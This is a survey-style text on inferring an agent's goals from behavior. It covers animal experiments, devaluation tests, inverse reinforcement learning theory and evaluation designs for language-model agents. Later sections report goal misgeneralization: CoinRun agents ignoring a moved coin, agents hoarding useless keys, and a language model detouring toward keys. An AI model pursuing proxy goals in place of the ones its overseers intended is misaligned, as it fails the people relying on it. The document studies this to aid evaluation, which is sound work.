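An animal can also want something and keep trying to get it in its usual way, despite having every chance to discover that this no longer works. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a narrow runway with a food cup they had eaten from before. A motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved twice as far as the chick did for 20 of the chicks, and half as far for the other 20.

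Let $d$ be a chick's distance from the cup. If the chick walks $x$ toward a cup that moves twice as far, the distance becomes

$$d - x + 2x = d + x$$

so every step toward the food makes things worse. To reach the cup, the chick has to walk a distance $d$ *away* from it and let it catch up. With the other motor setting, the distance becomes $d - x/2$, and the chick merely has to walk twice as far as usual.

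Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the food. Hershberger ran two versions of each setting. In one, only the cup moved, and in the other, the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with it.

| What moved | Cup moves twice as far | Cup moves half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 35% of trials successful | 99% |
| All visible surroundings | 22% | 94% |

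When Hershberger switched the motor off on the last day, all four groups succeeded in at least 96% of trials, so the chicks plainly wanted the food and could walk to it. Yet while the motor was running, half of those in the hardest condition kept chasing the cup down the runway and never got the food reliably, even when they started less than 8 centimeters away.

One chick in that condition, No. 3, did much better, succeeding in 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the runway with its head up, ignoring the cup, until a piece of glittering tape above the cup appeared straight in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. When it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping.

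Hershberger takes the other chicks' failure as support for Powers's theory of feedback, not as evidence that they had no goal. On this account, a chick picks something to approach, and its legs automatically act to reduce the distance it sees. Because the motor reverses the effect of each step, the same mechanism increases the distance. The chick can select a different target, as No. 3 did with the tape, but it can't easily reverse how it approaches one.

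The result counts against requiring a system with a goal to adapt whenever its actions have new effects. The chicks had up to 100 trials to learn what walking toward the cup did. Someone who applied the Intentional Agency Experiment strictly would say that most of them didn't want food. The better conclusion is that they pursue food through a mechanism that works in nearly every environment a chick will meet but that a motor can defeat.

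### The goose and the wasp

The greylag goose is another common example of an animal whose behavior continues regardless of its purpose. When a goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, hooks her beak over the egg and rolls it back, moving her beak from side to side to keep the egg on course. In the 1930s, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the study of animal behavior, found that if someone takes the egg away partway through, the goose keeps pulling her beak back to the nest as if the egg were still there.

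During the pull, the goose doesn't respond to losing the egg, although she could presumably feel the loss. But if an egg merely slips away, she settles on the nest, notices the egg lying outside and tries again. Her response to failure is visible only over the whole attempt to retrieve the egg, so only observing the whole attempt gives any reason to credit her with the goal of getting it back.

A more famous example is the digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She drags a paralyzed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the version that Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made popular, she does this forty times in a row and would never stop.

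*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced this account to its source and found that it leaves out half of the evidence. The French naturalist Henri Fabre did report forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported that wasps from another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after two or three tries. George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on an American wasp, which went back in alone four times on one day and seven times on the last day before dragging its prey straight in. In a related genus, wasps of one species repeated the visit up to twenty times before they stopped, and wasps of another species repeated it three or four times.

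The most systematic test that Keijzer found was by Jane Brockmann, who moved each of 31 wasps' prey to 15 different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten pulled the prey in without finishing the series, five stopped looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. These figures don't support the claim that the wasp "always" or "never" adapts.

Even the twelve persistent wasps are weak evidence that digger wasps act mindlessly. Brockmann thought that repeating the visit almost certainly helps them, because prey easily gets stuck if they pull it in backwards without repositioning it. Some related wasps also use the visit to turn around. A wasp that repeats a useful step after a disturbance may have no better option. Müller, in *The Foundations of Cognition*, warns against seeing intention in animals and machines without careful experiments. The wasp's reputation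 suggests that people can be just as careless when they deny intention.

### Stored values and planning

A program can reproduce the difference between a habit and a goal-directed action. Suppose it can press a lever for a pellet worth 1 or pull a chain for sugar water worth 0.5. One version of the program stores a single number for each action, based on the rewards that followed it. Another version, a planner, stores the outcome of each action and the value of each outcome, and uses them to calculate an action's value when it has to choose.

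Both now learn, away from the lever, that a pellet is worth −1.

| | Value of lever | Value of chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either program, before the change | 1 | 0.5 | Lever |
| Stored values, after the change | 1 | 0.5 | Lever |
| Planner, after the change | −1 | 0.5 | Chain |
| Stored values, after three bad pellets from the lever | 0.46 | 0.5 | Chain |

The last row assumes that each new reward $r$ moves the stored value $Q$ a tenth of the way toward $r$, by the rule $Q \leftarrow Q + 0.1(r - Q)$, so the values run 1, 0.8, 0.62 and 0.46. If an experimenter kept supplying pellets during the test, both programs might therefore switch within a few presses.

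*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* combines the two methods in one model, which plans only when a better choice is likely to be worth the time. The researchers tried to reproduce the pattern Adams had found in rats by giving the model a lever task in which the food's value fell from 1 to −1 after either moderate or long training. On this account, a habit can be a reasonable way to save time, and it leads to worse choices only when the value of the outcome changes.

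In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) turn devaluation into a test for any program that learns from reward. Their simplest version is a grid with an exit at each end. One exit gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2, so the program learns to head for the first from almost everywhere. The reward at the first exit then drops to 1. For a while, the program starts every trial close to that exit, behind a one-way passage, so it learns about the lower reward without practising going the other way. Then it starts from the middle of the grid.

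The score, called *regret*, adds up the training steps the program needs before it reliably goes to the better exit, weighted by how often it still fails. A program that learned a model of the grid and planned with it scored 0, even when the researchers made it learn ten times more slowly. Two programs that stored action values, Sarsa and Q-learning, scored about 14,900 and 39,500.

Having a model isn't enough for a system to adapt, though. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, had already failed van Seijen and colleagues' test. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found that two other programs with learned models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly. To find out why, they compared three simple planners that did equally well before the change, and found that only one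 of them adapted.

One of the planners that failed updated a position's value only while occupying that position, so what it learned near the exit never changed its values for the rest of the grid. The other predicted where it would be two steps later, and those predictions were based on its old route. After the disclosed change, both mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing. Sarsa kept walking to the first exit and collected its reward of 1, so the planners that changed their behavior did worse than the program that didn't. An experimenter should therefore check whether a new action serves the supposed goal better than the old one did.

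Wan and colleagues also do not judge a program that never mastered the original task. After the test, they let each program explore the whole grid with the new rewards. If a program failed the test but succeeds after this exploration, it can do the new task but had trouble applying local information to distant choices. The chicks' trials with the motor off served a similar purpose.

### Telling a language model in words

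People can learn that something has lost its value by being told, without having to fall ill. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants learned to tilt a vending machine left or right to get two different rewards, and had to answer six questions in a row correctly to show that they knew which direction gave which reward. The researchers then told them that one reward was now worth fewer credits and let them choose without any feedback.

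Evaluators can do the same with a language model by adding a sentence to its prompt. But the rat's situation at the lever is the same in both groups, while the added sentence is still in the language model's input when it chooses. The model might therefore react to the wording instead of working out what the change means for its goal.

Adams and Dickinson's design can be adapted to avoid this problem. Suppose the evaluator tells an agent to earn as much as it can, and that drawer 1 holds red tokens worth 5 each and drawer 2 holds blue tokens worth 3 each. The agent opens drawer 1. The evaluator then announces that red tokens are now worthless, without mentioning drawers, so the agent has to combine the two facts to see that it should switch. In a comparison run, the evaluator instead announces that *blue* tokens are worthless. An agent trying to earn more should switch only in the first case,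 while one that responds to any bad news by trying something else will switch in both.

Suppose the agent switches in 80% of runs after the news about red tokens, 55% after the news about blue tokens, and 5% with no news. An evaluator who compared only the first and last figures would attribute a 75-point effect to the agent's concern for earnings. Comparing the red-token runs with the blue-token runs instead reduces that estimate to 25 points.

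A system can also read a message as an instruction. "Red tokens are now worthless" sounds like advice to stop collecting them, and developers train models to respond to what users seem to want. To test whether an agent is responding to the fact or the hint, the evaluator could announce that blue tokens have gone up from 3 to 4. That draws attention to drawer 2, but drawer 1 is still the better choice. An agent that compares values should keep choosing drawer 1, while one that follows hints may switch. The evaluator should also vary the source of the message, since a model may obey a user but treat the same words in a price list as information.

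Role-play is harder to exclude. A model asked what it would do in a story about tokens may write what a sensible token collector would do, which shows only that it knows how such a character behaves. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having the model act through real tools, reporting the change in an ordinary tool result, and presenting the same choice as a game, a warehouse job and a bookkeeping task. If the model makes the same kind of choice each time, the choice is less likely to depend on a particular story. The model could still be playing the part of a diligent assistant. Anyone who defines goals by how well they predict behavior may not care whether the model has the goal or is playing a part, as long as the part never changes.

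A system that genuinely adapts to a change it is told about may adapt less in routine work. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* raises the possibility that telling people about a devaluation encourages them to deliberate, which would hide any habits they had. A model might likewise reason carefully about a change someone points out but overlook the same change in the middle of a long task. But in experiments that paid undergraduates to press buttons, instructions made them less sensitive to what the pressing actually earned. So evaluators need to compare how a model responds to a change they announce with how it responds to one it comes across by itself, such as a search result that lists two reservations instead of one.

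If the model doesn't switch, the evaluator should check whether it understood the announcement. The vending-machine researchers checked their participants' knowledge with questions, but a question in the middle of a test is a further hint. With a language model, the evaluator can keep that hint out of the original test by running the same conversation again and asking only in the second run what red tokens are worth. If the model answers wrongly, its failure to switch is little evidence about its goal. Even a right answer doesn't show whether the model believed the announcement or took it for part of a test.

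Finally, the evaluator has to decide what counts as the same action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which option 2 is to hide when the agent meets a bear, but to face the animal when it meets a lion. An agent that picks option 2 both times gives the same output but goes from cautious to reckless. Pona and colleagues therefore classify each action by its meaning in context, such as cautious or courageous, and use that to predict what the agent would do elsewhere. Their method leaves the choice of categories to the evaluator or to another language model. If an agent that used to hide from the bear now runs away from it, an evaluator who sorts actions by courage may see no change, while someone interested in whether the agent gives up its camp would see a large one.

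## How far behavior across environments can identify a goal

An evaluator who could watch an agent in any number of environments, and tell the agent about every change, would still have to infer its goal from its behavior. Computer scientists call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy from a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, while the inverse problem is to find the reward function from the policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how engineers use the method to infer from human driving what a self-driving car should aim for on unfamiliar roads.

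Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observer knows the environment and that the agent acts optimally in it. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the total reward that an agent with reward function $R$ can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The policy is optimal for $R$ exactly when

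$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

which means that no single departure from it would pay. Each of these inequalities excludes some reward functions, but together they usually leave a whole region of them. Ng and Russell called this *degeneracy*. It is a case of underdetermination, and no way of analyzing the same data can remove it, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function that makes the observed policy beat its rivals by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the rule for picking it is a convention and not evidence about the agent.

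### One mouse, two mazes

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a maze that has two attractive squares. In a simpler version with numbers, a mouse is in a corridor of seven squares, with cheese at the left end and a shiny ball at the right end. From every square, it walks to the cheese and stays there. The mouse may get a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the cheese and nothing from the ball, or it may also get 0.5 for each step at the ball.

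If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, then walking $n$ steps to a square with reward $r$ and staying there forever is worth

$$r \times 0.9^n \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10\,r \times 0.9^n$$

Even a mouse that likes the ball and is standing next to it should leave for the cheese. Staying at the ball is worth 5, while walking the six steps to the cheese is worth about 5.8, including the 0.5 the mouse collects before leaving. Both reward functions therefore give the same best policy from every square in the corridor.

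The experimenter puts the mouse in a second maze, where it starts with the ball 4 steps away in one direction and the cheese 11 steps away in the opposite direction.

| Starting point | Value of cheese | Value of ball if its reward is 0 | Value of ball if its reward is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the corridor | 7.29 | 0 | 3.65 |
| Second maze | 3.14 | 0 | 3.28 |

A mouse that cares only about cheese will make the long trip, but one that also likes the ball will go to the ball. The experimenter can narrow down how much the mouse likes the ball by changing the distances. If it goes to the ball when the cheese is 11 steps away, but to the cheese when that is 10 steps away, the ball is worth between 48% and 53% as much as the cheese ($0.9^7$ to $0.9^6$).

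These inferences require the mouse to know the layout of the second maze, since an undetected change could not separate the two reward functions.

### What choosing the environments buys

Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity concerns only how we write rewards down. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which we get by subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3. *Experimental* ambiguity, such as the doubt about the ball, remains only because nobody has run the right experiment.

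An experimenter who could build any environment at all from the same states would need surprisingly few experiments to remove the experimental kind. Amin and Singh's procedure has three searches:

1. Pair off the states and let the agent choose, in each pair, between staying where it is and moving to the other state. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
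3. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. Adjust $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent.

If the agent is indifferent at $\alpha = 0.3$, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. A single environment can offer a gamble in every state, so each environment halves the range of possible values of $\alpha$ for every state. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, each of the three searches takes about 7 environments, for a total of about 21.

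A psychologist studying a mouse can move the walls of a maze but can't make a step to the left take the mouse to the far side. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of 1,300 analyses that used a single maze got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5. For this restricted case, they prove that an experimenter who always picks the next maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions needs more mazes than the best possible strategy only by a logarithmic factor.

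No experiment can rule out the hypothesis that an agent gets the same reward everywhere. Any behavior would be optimal for such an agent, including behavior that looks like seeking cheese. But the hypothesis can still be very improbable given the data. If an indifferent agent chose at random between two options 20 times, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of making the same choices as an agent that wants cheese. Indifference would be a serious rival explanation only if the agent had some fixed habit that happened to produce those choices.

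### Ambiguities that remain

Amin and Singh assume an agent that never makes a mistake. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers one that takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones, so how often it takes each action is informative too. A single environment still leaves one number undetermined for every state. In a grid of 100 squares with 4 moves in each, there are 400 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each square add up to 1. The 100 undetermined numbers are the values of being in each square. Without them, an observer can't tell whether the agent takes a step for its immediate reward or for the rewards that come later.

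Cao and colleagues prove that adding a second environment lets an observer recover an agent's rewards up to an added constant, provided that the agent has the same reward function in both environments and its actions have sufficiently different effects. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to check whether the effects differ enough. The observer builds a matrix from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors. With $n$ states, the rewards are recoverable if and only if the matrix has rank $2n - 1$.

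These theorems cover rewards that depend on a state and an action. If a reward can also depend on where the action leads, an ambiguity called *potential shaping* survives any choice of environments that share a discount factor $\gamma$. It replaces the reward $R(s,a,s')$ for going from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ gives any number to each state. The agent in effect gets an advance when it enters a state and repays it when it leaves, so its best policy stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that such an ambiguity is a problem only if the remaining candidates give different results in the use someone has in mind. An evaluator who wants to predict the mouse's route can ignore potential shaping. One who wants to know whether the mouse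 enjoys the walk or merely puts up with it can't.

An agent may also care about things that never affect its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to recover the full reward function if some part of the world, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does. A cleaning robot might prefer sunny days, but it can't make the sun shine, so the preference doesn't affect how it cleans. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behavior in a fixed environment also gives no information about rewards in situations the agent never reaches.

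The choice of environments can matter more than their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids that contain the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Feedback in the first grid is enough to recover a reward function that works in both, but feedback in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. A mouse that always makes the best choice for a reward function $R$ behaves exactly like one that always makes the worst choice for $-R$, whatever the maze, so an observer without this knowledge can't tell them apart. Assuming that the mouse is competent excludes the second possibility, but real agents often plan badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues,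 2020) models an agent that looks only some way ahead, acts, and then plans again. In one example, an agent uses up its only key to get closer to a blue gem, when it needed to collect two other keys first. The method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a shortsighted planner with that goal would make this mistake. An observer with the wrong model of the planner could infer the wrong goal from the same path.

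### A known goal and an unknown belief

The agent must also know how each environment works, or the observer will mistake its errors for preferences. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) isolate this problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the observer knows exactly what the system wants, and that the system always takes the action it expects to serve that goal best. The observer doesn't know the system's internal model, meaning the relations of cause and effect that its choices reflect. They use this model to describe the system's behavior and make no claim about its internal mechanisms.

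A system is *grounded* in its training environment if, for every decision it could make, its internal model gives each outcome there the correct probability. Suppose someone fixes a variable $Z$ at the value $z$, and the system knows this. The system is *weakly predictable* under this change if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some other decision would be better under every internal model that fits the training data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

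Let utility $Y$ run from 0 to 1. Let $P_d(z)$ be the probability that $Z$ took the value $z$ by itself in training when the system made decision $d$, and let $\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z]$ be the average utility in those cases. By Theorem 1, if the system has no other inputs to consider, the observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z] \;>\; P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + \bigl(1 - P_{d^*}(z)\bigr)$$

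The left side is the least that $d$ could be worth after the change. Training showed how $d$ turns out when $Z$ is $z$ anyway, and the worst assumption about all the other cases is a utility of 0. The right side is the most that $d^*$ could be worth, with a utility of 1 in every case that training left open. The observer can therefore rule out $d^*$ only if the worst case for $d$ is better than the best case for $d^*$. (The full theorem has further terms for systems that receive other inputs.)

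This condition is hard to meet. If the decision doesn't affect $Z$, the left side is at most $P(z)$ and the right side is at least $1 - P(z)$, so the observer can't rule out anything unless $z$ occurred in more than half of training.

### Two medical AIs with the same training record

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, with the goal of getting as many patients as possible well. There are five equally common types of patient, and the AI can't see which type a patient is. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. After training, doctors consider using the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. The table shows whether each type gets well with each treatment, in training and with the second drug, according to two internal models the AI might have.

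| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Training, both models (0 / 1) | Second drug, model A (0 / 1) | Second drug, model B (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who get well | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

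The models agree about every patient in training. They also agree about types 1 and 4 afterward, because the second drug doesn't change those patients' blood pressure. They disagree about the other three types, whose blood pressure was never at level 1 in training. With the second drug, an AI with model A prefers treatment 1 by 0.8 to 0.2, and an AI with model B prefers treatment 0 by 0.8 to 0.4.

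The theorem confirms that the observer can't rule out either treatment. The left side minus the right side is $0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4$ for treatment 0 and $0.2 - (0.4 + 0.6) = -0.8$ for treatment 1. Neither difference is positive, and no recovery rates could have made either one positive, because only 40% of patients had blood pressure at level 1 in training. The AI might believe that treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 is anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Before seeing any data, the observer could only have placed that advantage between −1 and 1.

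### Carrying on because of a belief

In training, treatment 1 was the better choice under both models. So when the doctors tell the AI about the second drug, an AI with model A keeps choosing treatment 1 and one with model B switches.

Suppose model B is correct. The first AI then sticks with treatment 1, which now helps 40% of patients, when the other treatment would help 80%. It has exactly the goal its designers intended, but it expects treatment 1 to help 80% of patients. To the doctors, its failure to adapt looks like habit or a lack of concern for patients, because it knows about the second drug.

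Failure to adapt to a disclosed change is therefore weaker evidence about a system's goal if the system knows that something changed but may be wrong about the consequences. Suppose half of the AIs with the right goal would learn model A and half model B, so only half would still give treatment 1, while an AI acting from habit would always give it. Seeing the AI still give treatment 1 then favors habit by only 2 to 1 (1/0.5). Now suppose the AI first sees results for several hundred patients who took both drugs, after which only 5% of AIs with the right goal would still give treatment 1. The same behavior would then favor habit by 20 to 1 (1/0.05).

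Cohen's distal and proximal models of reward raise the same difficulty. In his example, a box displays a number, and a camera reads it and passes it to the agent as reward. The distal model equates reward with the number on the box, and the proximal model with the number the camera sees. Both models fit all of the agent's experience until something comes between the box and the camera.

Bellot and colleagues prove that training in several environments can narrow the range of possible preferences, while vague information about a change widens it. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much training data there is. Uncertainty about the goal also widens the range. If the AI pursues its own notion of recovery, which it applies to at least 90% of patients who really get well, the lower limit on treatment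 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64.

### Competence requires a model of the world

The medical AI was competent in only one environment. A system that does well in many environments can hold fewer false beliefs. Bellot and colleagues summarize two theorems about when an agent must have learned a *world model*, a model of how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned one if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. This second result holds when the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible performance, stays within a limit across a diverse enough set of simple tasks.

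These theorems can help an evaluator tell whether an AI acted on a false belief or a different goal. If the medical AI had chosen well both with and without the second drug, it could not have been relying on the wrong model. Similarly, if a robot has coped with many kinds of hidden dirt while working for a reward, a failure to understand rugs is a less plausible explanation for why it leaves dirt under one.

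But the assumptions are strong. Good performance in one environment or at one task isn't enough to meet them, and an evaluator can check them only by testing the system across a wide range of changes or tasks. Two systems with the same world model can also have different goals, just as a locksmith and a burglar may know the same things about locks.

### Inferring destinations from paths

The theorems mostly assume the observer knows the agent's complete policy, but in practice an observer may have only a few paths. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested current methods on simulated pedestrians, each walking to one of 24 places. All the places were open, but some pedestrians believed that certain ones were closed. A neural network received a pedestrian's earlier walks and the beginning of the current one, and had to infer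 the pedestrian's destination, preferences and beliefs.

Doering and colleagues compared it with Bayesian inverse planning, which gives each destination a probability based on how often the pedestrian has gone there before and how well the steps so far fit a short route to it. The table shows how often each method's top prediction was right.

| Part of the walk observed | Neural network | Bayesian inverse planning |
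|---|---|---|
| Half | 36% | 35% |
| All | 56% | 93% |

A random guess would be right about 4% of the time, and always guessing the place the pedestrian had visited most often was right 12% of the time. The Bayesian method had a large advantage because it assumed that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, which the simulation made them do. Even so, it was right 35% of the time at the halfway point, which suggests that half a walk often doesn't contain enough information to identify the destination.

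The network was worse at identifying false beliefs. It scored 33% on a measure called F1, on which 100% would mean finding every false belief and reporting no others. It scored this low even though it was trained on the pedestrians' actual beliefs and preferences, which nobody has for real people. One cue it could use was a change in habits. A pedestrian who often went to a café but has stopped going may believe it has closed. This inference is reasonable in the simulation, where preferences never change, but a real person might have stopped going because they no longer like coffee.

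Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the network without the part that infers beliefs. It predicted destinations about as well as the full network, to within one percentage point. So an observer can predict where someone is going without working out whether they avoid a place because they dislike it or because they think it is closed.

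## Experiments on trained agents in altered environments, and evidence from inside them

Doering and colleagues could check every inference against the preferences that programmers had written for the simulated pedestrians. An agent that learns from reward has no written goal to check against. Its trainers choose what to reward, but the agent may learn to pursue something else, and the trainers may not find out until the environment changes.

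### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or runs into obstacles has a capability failure instead.

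Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After practicing on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the agent reached it reliably. The researchers then stopped training and put the coin at a random spot within reach. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

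In every training level, the same moves led to both the coin and the right-hand end, so the agent's play was no evidence for one goal over the other. Moving the coin meant that the two goals required different moves. The agent could detect this change because the coin appears on its screen.

Success rates in this test don't by themselves show that the agent wanted the coin, since a coin often lies on the agent's way. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

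A missed coin is much stronger evidence than a collected one. If an agent that wanted coins would get 95% of them, each coin collected favors the coin goal by 0.95/0.555, or 1.7 to 1, while each miss favors the other goal by 0.445/0.05, or 8.9 to 1. Collecting six coins and missing four in ten levels would count against the coin goal by about 250 to 1.

Langosco and colleagues also changed the training levels. The original 100,000 had varied in almost everything except the coin's position. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the resulting agents ignored it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

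The agents' behavior was harder to fix in another game. Agents trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training did not stop agents from relying on the location until the region was quite large.

### More keys than chests

An agent can also come to value something that was only a means to its reward. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach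 the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more lopsided version of this game and calls a level *distinguishing* if the true goal and its rival lead to different behavior. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests mostly fail to distinguish an agent that values only chests from one that values keys too, because both collect the keys and open chests with them. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys usually makes long detours. Before running the agent, an evaluator can therefore work out which levels are worth testing.

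### A goal, or only a habit?

The CoinRun agent may have no goal, just a habit of moving right. Its network processes one frame at a time, has no memory, and doesn't learn during the test, so it can't discover that reaching the end of the level no longer earns a reward. Its persistence is therefore weaker evidence of indifference to the outcome than an overtrained rat's, because the rat has learned that the food is bad. The agent might even want the coin but, as Langosco and colleagues suggest, fail to recognize it away from its usual place.

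The researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable to test whether the agent was heading for it or just moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept going. No one has identified a stable destination for the agent, so its behavior fits a habit of moving right better than a goal of reaching the wall. But the habit can't be a memorized series of moves, because the agent jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters in levels it has never seen.

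The maze agent is a better candidate for having a goal. The way to the upper right corner of a maze often leads left or down, so the agent couldn't get there by always heading in the same direction. It reaches one place from many starting points and by many routes, which the cyberneticians would have counted as evidence of a goal. A similar test for the CoinRun agent would be a level where it has to go a long way left before it can reach the right-hand end.

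Langosco and colleagues also used the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares how few bits are needed to describe a path as an agent's and as a device's. They applied it to artificial paths on a grid, some of which imitated the maze agent by always leading to the place where the goal used to be. These took about 20 bits to describe as an agent's and 43 as a device's. Other paths imitated a policy that had memorized one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere, and these took about 104 bits as an agent's and 100 as a device's. The method thus distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence. It is less helpful for ruling out the habit reading, because the devices in the comparison react only to the square in front of them, and a trained network can have much more complicated habits.

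### A language model on a grid of text

An agent built on a language model gets its goal from its instructions, so researchers have a candidate goal to start from. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They gave it a complete grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. They instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it reasoned before choosing each step.

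The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares per side and from open floors to mazes. The share of moves that were among the best available fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in mazes.

The researchers then altered the grids without changing their difficulty, by mirroring, rotating and transposing them and by swapping the starting point with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. An agent that only moved right would have failed on a mirrored grid, so this is good evidence that no fixed direction explains the model's moves. The model had to change its moves to perform equally well. Reaching the same outcome in this way can be evidence of a goal, even though repeating the same movement, as in CoinRun, can be evidence against one.

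Keys caused trouble again, although this model received no reward for collecting them.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door on the way | 100% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | not applicable |

On the grids with a useless key and no door, 75% of the model's mistaken moves took it toward the key. When there were two routes, it usually took the one with the key, though it may have favored that route partly for other reasons. With about 100 runs of each kind, the four-point difference in success could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of text about games in its training data. If so, the stated goal explains most of the model's behavior, but this earlier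 association also affects it.

### A map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues trained *probes* to learn what the model represented about the grid. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Their probes took the activations from just before the model began to reason, together with the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was in that square. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

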